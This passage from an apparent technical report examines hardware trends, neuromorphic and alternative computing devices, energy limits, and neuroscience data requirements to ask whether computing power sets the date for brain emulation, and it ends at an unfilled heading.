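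Low precision doesn't help programs that need 64-bit numbers, so it broke the trend for only one type of work. Carlsmith thought that eight bits would probably be enough to represent a spike's effect at a synapse, so a machine that only has to match the brain's performance could benefit. Equations for the voltage in every piece of a neuron are more sensitive to low precision, because rounding errors can build up over thousands of steps.

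Stacked memory comes closest to the three-dimensional circuits that Kurzweil predicted. Manufacturers stack memory chips and place the stacks beside the processor, so more data can travel a shorter distance. Stacking has changed how engineers build computers, but it has only kept a slow trend going. Epoch AI found in 2023 that the memory capacity and bandwidth of AI chips doubled every four years. Blackwell's eight stacks deliver about 10 terabytes a second, three times as much as the H100's memory, but Blackwell's arithmetic is five times as fast as the H100's by Dally's measure.

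Most of the 5,000-fold gain is in arithmetic, so a brain simulation built from point neurons can use very little of it. In a table of energy figures that Dally uses, adding two 32-bit numbers takes 0.9 picojoules, and fetching a 32-bit number from a separate memory chip takes 640. If delivering a spike takes one fetch and one addition, an addition that used no energy would save about 0.1% of the total.

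A data centre can be made ten times larger with little or no breakthrough in hardware. In June 2024, the leading AI supercomputer in Pilz and colleagues' data was a Meta system with 24,576 chips, which cost about $900 million and used 40 megawatts. By March 2025 it was Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion and required 300 megawatts. Performance, number of chips, cost and power all rose about eightfold in nine months. This looks like a break in the trend on a graph of the largest machines, but it would not show up on a graph of computing per dollar.

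Running that many chips together still takes some invention. Dally estimates that training the leading AI models needed 10 million times as much computing in 2024 as in 2012. Chips became 5,000 times faster, and the remaining factor of 2,000 came from dividing each job among thousands of them. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so Nvidia designed network switches that add up the results on the way and halve the traffic. NUS School of Computing's *NUS hosts NVIDIA Chief Scientist William Dally for Distinguished Speakers Series* (2026) quotes the university's president, Tan Eng Chye, as saying that this "connective challenge", rather than computing power alone, often determines what is possible.

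### How much the present technology has left

The third premise of the breakthrough argument is that silicon chips can't close the remaining gap. Design techniques saturate just as manufacturing does, and some of the sources of recent growth are clearly running out. Fetching and decoding instructions now adds only about 11% to the energy Nvidia's chips spend on arithmetic, so eliminating this overhead would make them at most 1.1 times as efficient. Number formats have shrunk from 32 bits to four. Dally thinks they can go well below four, and that there is "room for a bunch of doublings", but he concedes that the easy gains are gone.

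Whether the premise is true depends on the target. Kurzweil's lower requirement of 10^16 operations a second for $1,000 is about a hundred times what that money bought at the end of 2025, using 16-bit numbers. Switching to four-bit numbers would provide a factor of eight, by Dally's figures. Manufacturing could supply the rest by the early 2050s if it continues to improve threefold every twelve years and chip prices stay the same. Silicon could therefore reach the target without another breakthrough, but about 15 years later than the present trend suggests.

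Simulating the electrical state of every piece of every neuron is much harder and takes 10^22 FLOP/s. At the end of 2025, $1 million bought about 10^17, so the gap is 100,000-fold. At the present rate of improvement, it would close in about 2054. Over those 28 years, manufacturing would improve chips about 13-fold at Dally's rate, and removing the instruction overhead would raise that to 14-fold. Shorter numbers would not help if the model needs 16 bits. The remaining factor of about 7,000 would have to come from new designs, lower prices or new devices, so the third premise looks right for a buyer with $1 million.

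A buyer with no fixed budget may not have to wait for prices to fall. Pilz and colleagues project that, if the trends up to 2025 continue, the largest AI supercomputer will reach 2 × 10^22 operations a second in June 2030, about 24 years before $1 million buys half as much. It would contain two million chips and cost $200 billion. Growth has been faster than projected so far. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, about three times the projection for June 2026. These are peak speeds, and a detailed simulation that ran at 2% of peak would need a machine 50 times larger.

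The projected machine would also need 9 gigawatts, about as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. Pilz and colleagues expect power shortages to stop the trend before shortages of chips or money do. AI companies may be able to avoid the problem by splitting a training run across several sites. Splitting a brain simulation would be much harder, because its processors have to exchange spikes every few milliseconds of simulated time.

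## Devices proposed to close the energy and memory gap

A shortage of power may limit the largest computers. The supercomputer LineShine draws about 42 million watts, roughly two million times the 20 or so watts that a human brain uses. Engineers have proposed many devices to narrow this gap, several of them modelled on the brain.

The factor of two million compares total power without accounting for how much computing the brain and the computer do. Operations per joule are a fairer measure. Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough to match the brain's performance. At that rate, a brain using 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, performs 5 × 10^13 operations per joule. An H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12 on 16-bit numbers, so the brain is about 36 times as efficient. This ratio is as uncertain as the estimate of the brain's computing. At 10^17 FLOP/s the brain would be about 3,600 times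 as efficient as the H100, and at 10^13 the H100 would be more efficient.

### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

To send a bit along a wire, a chip must charge it, which takes ½CV² of energy, where C is the wire's capacitance and V is the voltage. A longer wire has more capacitance, so the energy grows with distance, and long wires also need extra circuits to keep the signal readable. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (Lee and Bruck, 2026) puts the typical distance from a processor to its main memory at about a centimetre. The shortest feasible distance on a chip is about a micrometre, ten thousand times shorter.

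Smaller transistors have reduced the energy needed for arithmetic much more than the energy needed to fetch data from memory. Between the 45-nm and 7-nm generations, the energy of a 32-bit floating-point operation fell from 3.7 picojoules to 1.31, while fetching 64 bits from ordinary memory chips still took about 1,300 picojoules. The fetch used to take about 350 times as much energy as the operation, and now takes about 1,000 times as much. Stacked memory beside the processor reduces the fetch energy to between 250 and 450 picojoules.

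These figures give a rough minimum power for simulating a brain on conventional hardware. If 10^14 synapses each receive one spike a second, the computer has to look up each synapse once a second. At one 64-bit fetch per lookup, that takes 130 kilowatts with ordinary memory and 25 to 45 kilowatts with stacked memory. A brain uses 20 watts for everything it does, including delivering these spikes, so each delivery takes at most 0.2 picojoules on average. The fetches alone would therefore use over a thousand times the brain's total power.

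Lee and Bruck also argue that the brain spends most of its energy on computing and little on moving data. As evidence, they divide the brain's 20 watts by an estimated 10^18 operations a second, which gives only 0.02 femtojoules per operation (a femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule). This shows that the total energy per operation is small, but it doesn't show how the brain divides that energy between computing and communication.

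### The Landauer limit and the room left in silicon

Landauer's principle, which sets a ceiling on the brain's own operations, also applies to chips. Erasing a bit turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into one. The lost distinction has to show up somewhere else as disorder, which means heat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, calculated the minimum energy for erasing one bit:

E = k × T × ln 2

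where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. It applies only to very slow erasure, and erasing a bit quickly takes more.

A floating-point operation erases several bits, because it takes in two numbers and produces one. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher calls a rough research note, assumes about ten erasures for an operation on 8-bit numbers. The limit would then be 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, about three million times the note's figure of 10^13 for chips at the time.

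Conventional chips will stop improving long before that. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, estimated how far CMOS, the standard type of silicon circuit, can go. They added the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × V²)

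They gave each quantity a range, because its best achievable value is unknown, and drew values at random many times. The number of switches in a 4-bit operation, for example, ranged from 30 to 3,000. The central estimate was 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule for 4-bit numbers and 2.9 × 10^14 for 16-bit numbers. The 16-bit figure is about 200 times the H100's efficiency, and they put the plausible range of improvement at 50 to 1,000 times.

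In slides from Sandia National Laboratories (2023), an advocate of reversible logic, a rival technology, saw much less room for improvement, putting conventional chips only about ten times short of their ultimate efficiency. That figure concerns low-level devices, whereas Ho and colleagues also allowed for circuits that need fewer switches and shorter wires, which may explain part of the difference. If efficiency keeps doubling every two years, as Rahman found for leading AI chips, a 200-fold gain over the H100 would take about 15 years, until the late 2030s, while a tenfold gain would take less than seven years.

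At the energy-efficiency limit that Ho and colleagues estimated, 20 watts would provide about 6 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. If Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain is right, conventional silicon could then match a brain's performance using the same power. Modelling the electrical state of every piece of every neuron, at 10^22 FLOP/s, would still take about 34 megawatts.

### Neuromorphic machines

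Neuromorphic hardware reduces data movement by storing each synapse's strength beside the circuit that uses it. The circuits work mostly when a spike arrives, so silent neurons use little energy. The term dates to a 1990 paper by Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology, according to a Communications of the ACM article from the early years of the Human Brain Project. The article also describes a choice between analog and digital circuits that still divides the field. Analog circuits, which represent a neuron's voltage with a real voltage, save power but are sensitive to noise and to differences between transistors. Digital circuits behave predictably but need more transistors for the same job.

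IBM chose digital circuits for TrueNorth, a 2014 chip that grew out of SyNAPSE, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA set up in 2008. Dharmendra Modha, who had led the cat-scale simulation, planned a system with two billion cores and 100 trillion synapses. The magazine compared this with a mouse's brain, although 100 trillion is a common estimate for a human's. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) lists TrueNorth as having a million neurons and 256 million synapses and using roughly 65 milliwatts. By those specifications, Modha's 100 trillion synapses would take about 390,000 chips and 25 kilowatts. IBM's more recent chip, NorthPole, keeps memory beside the processing but is not strictly a spiking design. Its best result is in image recognition, where it is up to five times as energy-efficient as an H100.

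SpiNNaker, which Steve Furber led at the University of Manchester, uses many small ARM processors, the type found in mobile phones. Each processor simulates neurons in software, so researchers can change the neuron model without making a new chip. Furber's team planned a million-core machine that would simulate a billion simple neurons, about 1% of a human brain, in real time, and the machine started up in 2018. In a later real-time test, researchers simulated a small patch of cortex with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, far fewer neurons than the planned billion. SpiNNaker2, which Manchester developed with engineers in Dresden, has about 150 cores per chip. The large machine in Dresden is designed to simulate roughly five billion neurons.

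A group in Heidelberg designed its BrainScaleS system for speed, putting 200,000 analog neurons and 50 million synapses on a single silicon wafer. Karlheinz Meier, who headed the project, said it could simulate a day of brain activity in ten seconds, nearly 9,000 times faster than real time. This would suit research on slow processes such as learning. Meier next aimed to build a 20-wafer system with four million neurons and a billion synapses within two years.

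Intel's Hala Point has the most detailed specifications. The system, which Intel delivered to Sandia National Laboratories, has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and supports up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses using at most 2,600 watts (Intel, 2024). Intel says it can run all its neurons 20 times faster than a human brain. These figures are capacities and ratings, not results from a brain simulation, and Intel says the machine "is not intended for neuroscience modeling".

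Intel also claimed up to 20 quadrillion operations a second on ordinary neural networks, at over 15 trillion operations a second per watt. The efficiency test used random noise as input to a network with 90% of its connections removed and only 10% of its neurons active. The machine's rated maximum is 380 trillion synaptic operations a second, about a fiftieth of 20 quadrillion, so the larger figure seems to include operations that the machine skips because they would multiply by zero.

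The lower figure is more useful for brain simulation. At 2,600 watts and 380 trillion synaptic operations per second, Hala Point uses about 7 picojoules per operation. That is at least 35 times less than a fetch from stacked memory and about 35 times more than the brain's 0.2 picojoules. On a logarithmic scale, Hala Point by its ratings closes about half of the gap between stacked memory and the brain.

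Storage is a bigger problem. Hala Point has only about 111 synapses per neuron, while a human neuron has at least 1,000. Matching the brain's number of neurons would take about 75 such machines, but storing 100 trillion synapses would take about 780. Those 780 machines would contain about 900,000 chips and draw up to 2 megawatts.

Even this assumes that a real brain's wiring fits the chips as well as the specifications suggest. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) tested this with the mapped brain of a fruit fly. Its 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses filled 12 chips, which are specified to hold 12 million neurons and 1.4 billion synapses. The network used little more than 1% of the neuron capacity and 3.5% of the synapse capacity, mainly because each core has little memory for the lists of connections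 entering and leaving its neurons. At the same density, 100 trillion synapses would need 24 million chips. At Hala Point's maximum power per chip, those chips would draw about 54 megawatts, more than LineShine draws.

This was a first attempt, and better software may fit more onto each chip. Wang and colleagues report that the simulation ran orders of magnitude faster than on conventional hardware, with a larger advantage when fewer neurons were firing. The simulation is probably the best evidence that neuromorphic machines can simulate brains, because it uses measured wiring instead of random connections.

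Conventional chips can hold a fly's brain too. *FPGAFly* (2026) fits a fly network of 166,700 neurons onto one FPGA, a mass-produced chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture, partly by having neurons share stored values. Western Sydney University's DeepSouth, announced in December 2023, also uses FPGAs. The university planned to switch it on in April 2024 and gave its design speed as 228 trillion synaptic operations a second, comparable to some estimates for the human brain. Hala Point is rated for more operations a second but can store only about a thousandth of a human brain's synapses.

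Chinese groups have built machines of similar size. Patel and Singh describe Darwin Monkey, which has 960 chips, over two billion neurons and 100 billion synapses, and draws about 2,000 watts. It has about 50 synapses per neuron, even fewer than Hala Point. Patel and Singh also describe Tianjic, an earlier chip that can run both spiking networks and ordinary artificial ones.

| System | Neurons | Synapses | Power | Speed | Type of figure |
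|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth, one chip | 1 million | 256 million | 65 milliwatts | real time | design capacity |
| BrainScaleS, one wafer | 200,000 | 50 million | – | about 9,000 times real time | design capacity |
| SpiNNaker, full machine | 1 billion | – | – | real time | design capacity |
| SpiNNaker, patch of cortex | 77,000 | 300 million | – | real time | demonstrated run |
| Hala Point | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | up to 2,600 watts | 20 times real time | design capacity |
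| Loihi 2, fruit fly on 12 chips | 140,000 | 50 million | – | far faster than conventional simulation | demonstrated run |
| Darwin Monkey | over 2 billion | 100 billion | about 2,000 watts | – | design capacity |

The two demonstrated runs used thousands of times fewer neurons than the largest systems are designed to hold. Conventional supercomputers have run networks of 86 billion point neurons, but they used far more power.

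### Memristors and in-memory computing

In 2008, researchers at Hewlett-Packard announced that they had made a memristor, a component the engineer Leon Chua had predicted in 1971. Its resistance depends on the current that has already passed through it, and it keeps that resistance when the power is off. One small device can therefore store a number and compute with it.

The computation uses two basic laws of electricity. Suppose that memristors connect every row of a grid of wires to every column. Applying a voltage V to a row sends a current through each memristor on it equal to V times the memristor's conductance G, the inverse of its resistance. The currents that reach the same column add up, so the total in column j is

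I_j = G_1j × V_1 + G_2j × V_2 + G_3j × V_3 + …

This is the weighted sum that a point neuron computes. The grid works out every column at once, and the stored weights never move.

Around 2011, Hewlett-Packard expected to have memristor memory on the market in 2013. Enthusiasts calculated that the 10^14 devices needed to represent a brain's synapses would soon cost about $200,000. They thought a brain built this way might run a million times faster than a biological one. Sceptics replied that a synapse does more than store a number. For example, it grows, and where it ends up connecting is part of what the brain has learned. Some enthusiasts conceded that memristors were not essential and might improve performance only about tenfold over ordinary components. They thought faster links between chips would matter more.

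Memristor products did not arrive on time. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard switched The Machine, a computer it had planned to build around memristors, to ordinary memory. In 2026 Patel and Singh still described memristive synapses as early-stage research.

Most in-memory computing chips now sold put small digital processors into ordinary memory. Samsung places arithmetic circuits next to the banks of a stacked memory chip, where they can read 4.92 terabytes a second, four times as much as the chip can send to an outside processor. SK Hynix does something similar with graphics memory. UPMEM sells memory modules with simple processor cores beside the memory.

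Placing computing beside the data has saved much less energy in tests than predicted. Lee and Bruck, one of whom works for SK Hynix, calculate that it should cut energy use at least 30-fold when a fetch uses 1,000 times as much energy as an operation. UPMEM claimed a 20-fold gain in power efficiency. But in later tests on its hardware, some database operations used only 11% to 20% less energy, and others used 58% more.

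The extra circuits also take up space that could have held data, which is a serious drawback for a brain simulation because it needs a lot of memory. A design that halved the energy of each fetch but also halved the memory per chip would need twice as many chips.

### Optical links, stacked chips, reversible logic and cultured neurons

Light can carry data over long distances with less loss than electricity, and an optical circuit can multiply numbers as light passes through it. Researchers demonstrated such multiplication in 2017 with a chip that recognized spoken vowels. But converting signals between light and electricity takes most of the energy, noise limits precision, and nobody has a practical optical memory. Patel and Singh note that companies that set out to compute with light have found their most immediate market in communication. Lightmatter's Passage M1000, for example, announced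 in 2025, has a total optical bandwidth of 114 trillion bits a second.

One Passage has ample bandwidth for a brain's spikes. At 37 bits per spike and one spike per neuron per second, the whole brain produces about 3.7 trillion bits a second, and one Passage could send every spike to about 30 destinations. Extra bandwidth does not solve the harder problems for a simulation, which are delay and the handling of very small messages.

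Stacking chips, or making one chip as large as a wafer, keeps data close to the processor. Stacked memory has already cut the energy needed to fetch data by a factor of about three to five. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) reports that moving data within the Cerebras CS-3, a processor that covers most of a wafer, used much less energy than moving it between H100s, provided that the program fitted on a single wafer. Storing a human brain's connections in on-chip memory would take 120 square metres of silicon, or about 1,700 standard wafers, with no room left for processors. Stacking the wafers would shorten the wires but make heat harder to remove.

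Reversible logic avoids the Landauer limit, which applies only to erasing information, by keeping enough information to recover a circuit's inputs. Charles Bennett of IBM showed in 1973 that any computation can be done this way. In practice, the circuits charge and discharge slowly and recover most of the energy for the next step. Slower steps waste less energy, but they also mean that a reversible machine needs many more circuits to finish a job in the same time. This suits brain simulation in one respect, because neurons are slow and the work divides easily. But reversible logic was still at the research stage when Sandia presented the technology's prospects in 2023.

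Some researchers use living cells. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) describes a prototype that the National University of Singapore, the data-centre operator DayOne and the Australian company Cortical Labs built. Each of its 20 units holds about 800,000 human neurons, grown from stem cells on chips that stimulate them and record their activity. The neurons last about six months. The rack holds 16 million neurons in total and uses 800 to 1,000 watts, mostly to run the electronics and keep the cells alive. Per neuron, that is at least 50 times as much power as Darwin Monkey uses and over 200,000 times as much as a brain uses. A larger system could spread the life support over more cells, but nobody has published a benchmark showing how much useful computing the cells do.

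### Why graphics processors have kept their place

Patel and Singh report that graphics processors still account for about 80% of AI chip revenue. They find that no single design is best for every task. They expect in-memory, neuromorphic and optical devices to work alongside graphics processors, not replace them.

Software is the most persistent obstacle. Programmers have written years' worth of code for graphics processors, and a new device starts with almost none. Spiking chips also need different algorithms. One way to run an existing network on them is to replace its units with spiking neurons, but the converted network typically needs many time-steps to approximate each original value, which slows it down. The alternative is to train a spiking network from scratch. SpikeGPT, an early spiking language model, has at most 216 million parameters (adjustable weights), far fewer than leading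 language models. SpikeGPT's developers report a roughly fivefold energy saving on suitable hardware.

Precision is a problem for the analog devices. Two memristors set to the same value may differ slightly, and noise disturbs both. A running network can tolerate some of this error, but training makes many small changes to the weights, and these are easily lost in the noise. Digital neuromorphic chips avoid the problem but are less efficient. Collins reports in *As Moore's law nears its physical limits* that Kwabena Boahen, an engineer at Stanford, said the digital chip TrueNorth was 20 times less efficient than his own partly analog system, Neurogrid, would have been with the same transistors.

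New devices also sell in small numbers, which makes them expensive. Intel lent Hala Point's predecessors to researchers rather than selling them, and The Next Platform's *Sandia Pushes the Neuromorphic AI Envelope with Hala Point Supercomputer* (2024) reported that Intel had no plans to sell Hala Point either. Even a rich company may not find enough demand for an unusual chip. Tesla wound down Dojo, its own design for training AI, in 2025, and Elon Musk called the second generation an "evolutionary dead end".

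Graphics processors also keep improving. At Rahman's rate, they erase a fivefold advantage in efficiency in less than five years and a 20-fold advantage in less than nine, and a new chip can easily take that long to get from the laboratory to the market. Todd Hylton, who set up the SyNAPSE programme, told Communications of the ACM that neuromorphic researchers "got steamrolled for decades" by Moore's Law. He thought this had ended, but graphics processors were only beginning the 5,000-fold improvement that Dally describes.

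Graphics processors have a further advantage on ordinary AI work because they can use each fetched weight many times. If a chip processes requests from 100 users together, one fetch serves 100 multiplications, so the energy used to fetch the weight falls from 1,300 picojoules per multiplication to 13. A simulation of a single brain cannot reuse weights this way, since a spike uses each synapse only once. The data-movement problem that neuromorphic designers want to solve is therefore much worse for brain simulation than for the AI work that pays for most chips.

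### The advocates' reply

Boahen argued for brain-like chips because conventional ones become less reliable as their transistors shrink. Smaller transistors have fewer paths for electrons, so a single fault can block the current. He expected about 4% of the smallest transistors to fail, which is more than a conventional processor can tolerate, but a brain works well with unreliable neurons. He therefore proposed to compute with analog signals, communicate with digital spikes, and copy the brain's hierarchy, distributed processing and feedback, so that the system would keep working when components failed. In the late 2010s he expected to have computers with all these features in another two or three years.

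Boahen's argument is plausible as engineering, but it gives little help in forecasting when brain-scale computing will arrive. He said that such machines were "not going to replace current computers". He had in mind medical implants and small drones, where a few watts matter a great deal. A brain-scale computer in a data centre has a looser power limit.

Most comparisons of neuromorphic chips with graphics processors use tasks that suit the graphics processors. The fruit-fly run suggests that neuromorphic chips do much better on networks with sparse spikes and irregular wiring, like those in a brain simulation. If researchers could fit real wiring onto the chips at close to the advertised density, a human-sized network would use about 2 megawatts, a twentieth of LineShine's power. At one doubling of efficiency every two years, this one-time gain would bring forward the date of an energy-limited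 simulation by about nine years, or more if neuromorphic chips also kept improving faster than conventional ones.

### Whether electricity is expensive enough to matter

Some people argue that the brain's efficiency is irrelevant to when machines will match it, because even a brain-like program that used 10,000 times as much power as a brain would use less than the minimum wage in electricity. Such a program would draw 200 kilowatts, which costs $20 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. That is well below the cost of a skilled worker but more than many minimum wages, though cheaper electricity could change the second comparison.

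The argument holds for some targets but not others. The next table uses the H100's efficiency and the limit that Ho and colleagues estimated, both at 16-bit precision and the same electricity price.

| Target | FLOP/s | Electricity per hour, H100 | Electricity per hour, estimated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching performance, Carlsmith's central estimate | 10^15 | 7 cents | less than 1 cent |
| Modelling the brain's signals, top of Carlsmith's range | 10^17 | $7 | 3 cents |
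| Spiking network, every synapse updated each millisecond | 10^19 | $700 | $3.40 |
| Electrical state of each piece of each neuron | 10^22 | $700,000 | $3,400 |

These costs assume that the chips run at peak speed, but brain simulations run well below it. On the other hand, if a spiking program fetches a synapse only when a spike arrives, its memory fetches would cost only about $2.50 to $13 an hour at one spike a second.

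For a machine that only has to match a person's performance, the objection is right. Electricity costs little compared with the hardware. An H100 that costs $30,000 and lasts three years costs about $1.14 an hour, while its electricity costs about seven cents. Free electricity would cut the total by only 6%, so a much more energy-efficient device would not bring the date forward much unless it were also cheaper to make.

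The objection fails for a detailed copy of a brain. At $100 an hour, one can buy one megawatt of power, which supports about 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s at the estimated limit of conventional chips. An emulation that needed more than that would cost more to run than a worker paid $100 an hour, even if the chips were free, unless electricity prices fell or a new kind of device replaced CMOS. A government or a research institute might still pay to run one, so the limit affects when emulations could compete with workers more than when the first one could run.

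Efficiency also affects timing through heat. A cooling system can remove only so many watts from a chip, so a chip can become faster only if each operation uses less energy. An H100 draws about 700 watts. At the estimated efficiency limit, a chip with the same power could perform at most about 2 × 10^17 operations a second with 16-bit numbers. After that, computing per dollar could grow only if chips became cheaper to make or easier to cool. The trend in computing per dollar that forecasters extend therefore depends on energy efficiency, even though electricity is a small part of the cost.

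## Whether computing power sets the date

Cheaper or more efficient computers will bring brain emulation or artificial intelligence sooner only if hardware is the last requirement to be met. Advocates of steady scaling and of hardware breakthroughs both tend to assume that it will be. The two technologies have different requirements besides hardware, so this assumption could be true for only one of them.

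### What an emulation needs besides a computer

To emulate a brain, researchers must scan it finely enough to see how its neurons connect, turn the scan into a model whose neurons behave like the originals, and run the model on a powerful enough computer. Zanichelli and colleagues add that modelling depends on recordings from living brains, because a wiring map doesn't show how the neurons respond to their inputs.

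For the worm *C. elegans*, computing has been ahead of the other two requirements for decades. Schons estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that one 1980s chip could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, over six times as many as the worm has. Yet no one has built a complete working model of the worm. The best recordings capture about half of its neurons when researchers hold it still, and less than a third when it moves freely. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and no software can follow all the shapes its body makes.

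### Wiring maps and recordings

To map a brain's wiring, researchers usually cut dead tissue into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph them with electron microscopes, and use software to trace each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes, which has been the most expensive step. Correcting the map of the fruit fly's 140,000 neurons took 33 person-years. Schons reports that a single mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. At that rate, a mouse's 70 million neurons would take about 1.4 million person-years.

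Automation is quickly reducing this cost. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that correcting a mouse map would cost $7 billion to $21 billion and that the whole project could take 17 years. Google has since released PATHFINDER, a tracing program that, according to its developers, makes correction 84 times faster. Schons now thinks a mouse map could take about five years and cost between $100 million and a few hundred million dollars.

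Mapping a human brain would be a much larger job. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that photographing one within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, the images would take up at least 2 × 10^21 bytes. The largest human sample mapped so far is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and its first release included only 104 fully corrected cells out of about 16,000. These are problems of money and scale, though, since work on dead tissue can take as long as necessary.

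Recording a living brain is harder. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can pick out single cells only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. The largest recordings cover about a million mouse neurons, each read about 20 times a second, for a total of about 20 million readings a second. Schons calculates that reading every neuron 200 times a second would require 14 billion readings a second for a mouse brain and 17.2 trillion for a human brain.

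In the 1980s, researchers managed about 1,000 readings a second, so the rate has doubled roughly every 2.8 years. Extending that trend Moravec's way gives a date of about 2080 for a complete recording of a human brain at single-neuron resolution. But Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that the trend can continue that long. They expect physical and ethical limits to permanently prevent such recordings.

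They therefore propose to predict a neuron's behaviour from its shape and molecules. Researchers would learn the relationship in small animals such as fish larvae, whose neurons they can both record and map, and then apply it to larger brains. Some evidence suggests this could work. Holler and colleagues found in 2021 that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength in part of the mouse cortex. But a model needs other properties besides strength, and nobody has shown that the method works for a whole brain.

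Even complete recordings might not be enough, because different circuits can produce the same activity. To tell them apart, experimenters have to stimulate particular neurons and record how others respond. The wiring map makes this more practical in the fruit fly, where only about 0.01% of pairs of neurons are directly connected. If the other pairs have little direct influence on each other, experimenters can skip almost all the possible tests.

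The modelling problem also affects the hardware date, because the computing power an emulation needs depends on how much biological detail it must include. An experiment on a fish larva could therefore shift the forecast for human-scale hardware by decades without any change in chips.

### Sandberg's simulation

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to combine all these uncertainties in one forecast. His Monte Carlo model draws a random value for each unknown quantity, calculates the result, and repeats this 100,000 times to show how widely the results vary.

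Each scenario starts with a level of biological detail, usually close to a model of the neurons' electrical activity. This level sets the computing requirement. The program then draws a budget between a million and a billion dollars. To project the price of computing, it resamples historical data and fits an S-curve, which eventually levels off. The hardware date is the year when the budget buys enough computing.

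For the other requirements, the program picks a year within the next three decades when serious research on scanning begins. It adds a scanning time that averages about ten years, and separately a much more variable time for the neuroscience. The emulation arrives when the slowest of the three is ready:

arrival = the latest of (hardware date, scanning date, neuroscience date).

The median arrival date for emulation was 2064. Half the dates fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% came before 2040. Hardware was the last prerequisite to arrive in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. These figures assume that emulation is possible, and they leave out the 20% of scenarios in which computing levelled off before it met the requirement.

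The results depend heavily on how Sandberg projected computing. With an older set of price data, the median moved only to 2059, but hardware came last in just 32% of scenarios and never became good enough in 51%. When he replaced the S-curve with exponential growth that never levels off, the median moved to 2115. The date is later despite the lack of a limit because a pure exponential has to fit the whole history of computing, including its slow early decades, so it grows more slowly in the years that matter to the forecast.

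Price trends since 2014 allow a rough check of Sandberg's result. The middle of his budget range, on a logarithmic scale, is about $30 million. If computing per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years, that budget will buy 10^22 FLOP/s, enough to simulate the electrical state of every piece of every neuron, in about 2046. If the simulation runs at only 2% of peak speed, the budget won't be enough until about 2055. Both dates are before his median, so hardware may be less likely to come last than his main result suggests.

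The neuroscience date is the weakest part of the model. Sandberg calls it the hardest to estimate and describes the model as largely a combination of his own guesses, so 35% is a poor measure of the chance that neuroscience will come last. The model is more useful for showing how the consequences depend on which requirement is met last.

If hardware is the last requirement to be met, the first emulation will cost at least a million dollars to run, and emulations of smaller animals will probably provide years of warning. If neuroscience is last, computers may already be far more powerful than necessary. After a sudden discovery, someone with a million dollars could run thousands of emulations at once, or one at very high speed. In some scenarios they could run billions, although Sandberg doubts that these scenarios deserve much weight.

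### Recent forecasts for brain emulation

Newer forecasts give more weight to data. In *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations based on technological trends*, Igarashi (2025) extrapolates trends in supercomputers, brain wiring maps, cell-type classification and large-scale recordings. Igarashi concludes that in 2024 both computing power and brain data were still insufficient to simulate a human brain. He expects a cellular-level simulation of a mouse brain in about 2034 and of the brain of a marmoset, a small monkey, in about 2044.

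Forecasts based only on computing power give much earlier dates. *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model* (2019), which describes the MONET simulation of the cortex, predicted that the exascale machines of the 2020s would run realistic spiking simulations of the whole brain. LineShine, an exascale machine, has since run a network with enough neurons and synapses for a whole brain, but the wiring was mostly random. The computer was powerful enough, as predicted, but the data for a realistic model did not exist.

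Schons, who led the project behind the 2025 report on brain emulation, expects a convincing mouse emulation to cost about $1 billion and a human one to cost tens of billions, if emulation first succeeds with an insect or a young fish. He warns that either could easily cost ten times as much. The human figure looks low, because his own extrapolation puts the first human wiring map alone at about $100 billion. He also expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so they would not reproduce anyone's memories or personality.

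Neuroscientists in general expect a longer wait. For *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 of them, most of whom had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. The median respondent gave about a 40% chance that the structure of a preserved brain would be enough to build an emulation, even in theory. Only 7% to 12% of those invited took part, so the respondents may not be representative.

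| Forecast | Small animal | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, 2014 | – | – | 2064 |
| Igarashi, 2025 | – | about 2034 | probably after 2044 |
| Survey of neuroscientists, median, 2024 | worm, 2045 | 2065 | 2125 |
| Schons, 2026 | fly or fish, about 2029–2034 | 2030s | late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |

The dates in the table are for different achievements. Igarashi forecasts a simulation with the right cells, while Sandberg and the survey deal with whole brain emulation. Still, the survey's date for a worm is later than Schons's date for a fly, which has over 400 times as many neurons as the worm. Either animal's brain already fits on ordinary hardware, so the two dates differ mainly because of different expectations about how quickly neuroscientists will learn to turn maps into working models.

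Computing power may be the last requirement to be met for a detailed human emulation, but a lack of data is currently the tighter limit. Schons doubts that AI will remove this limit quickly. AI can speed up tracing and analysis, but the laboratory work still takes as long as the chemistry and physics require.

### The software objection

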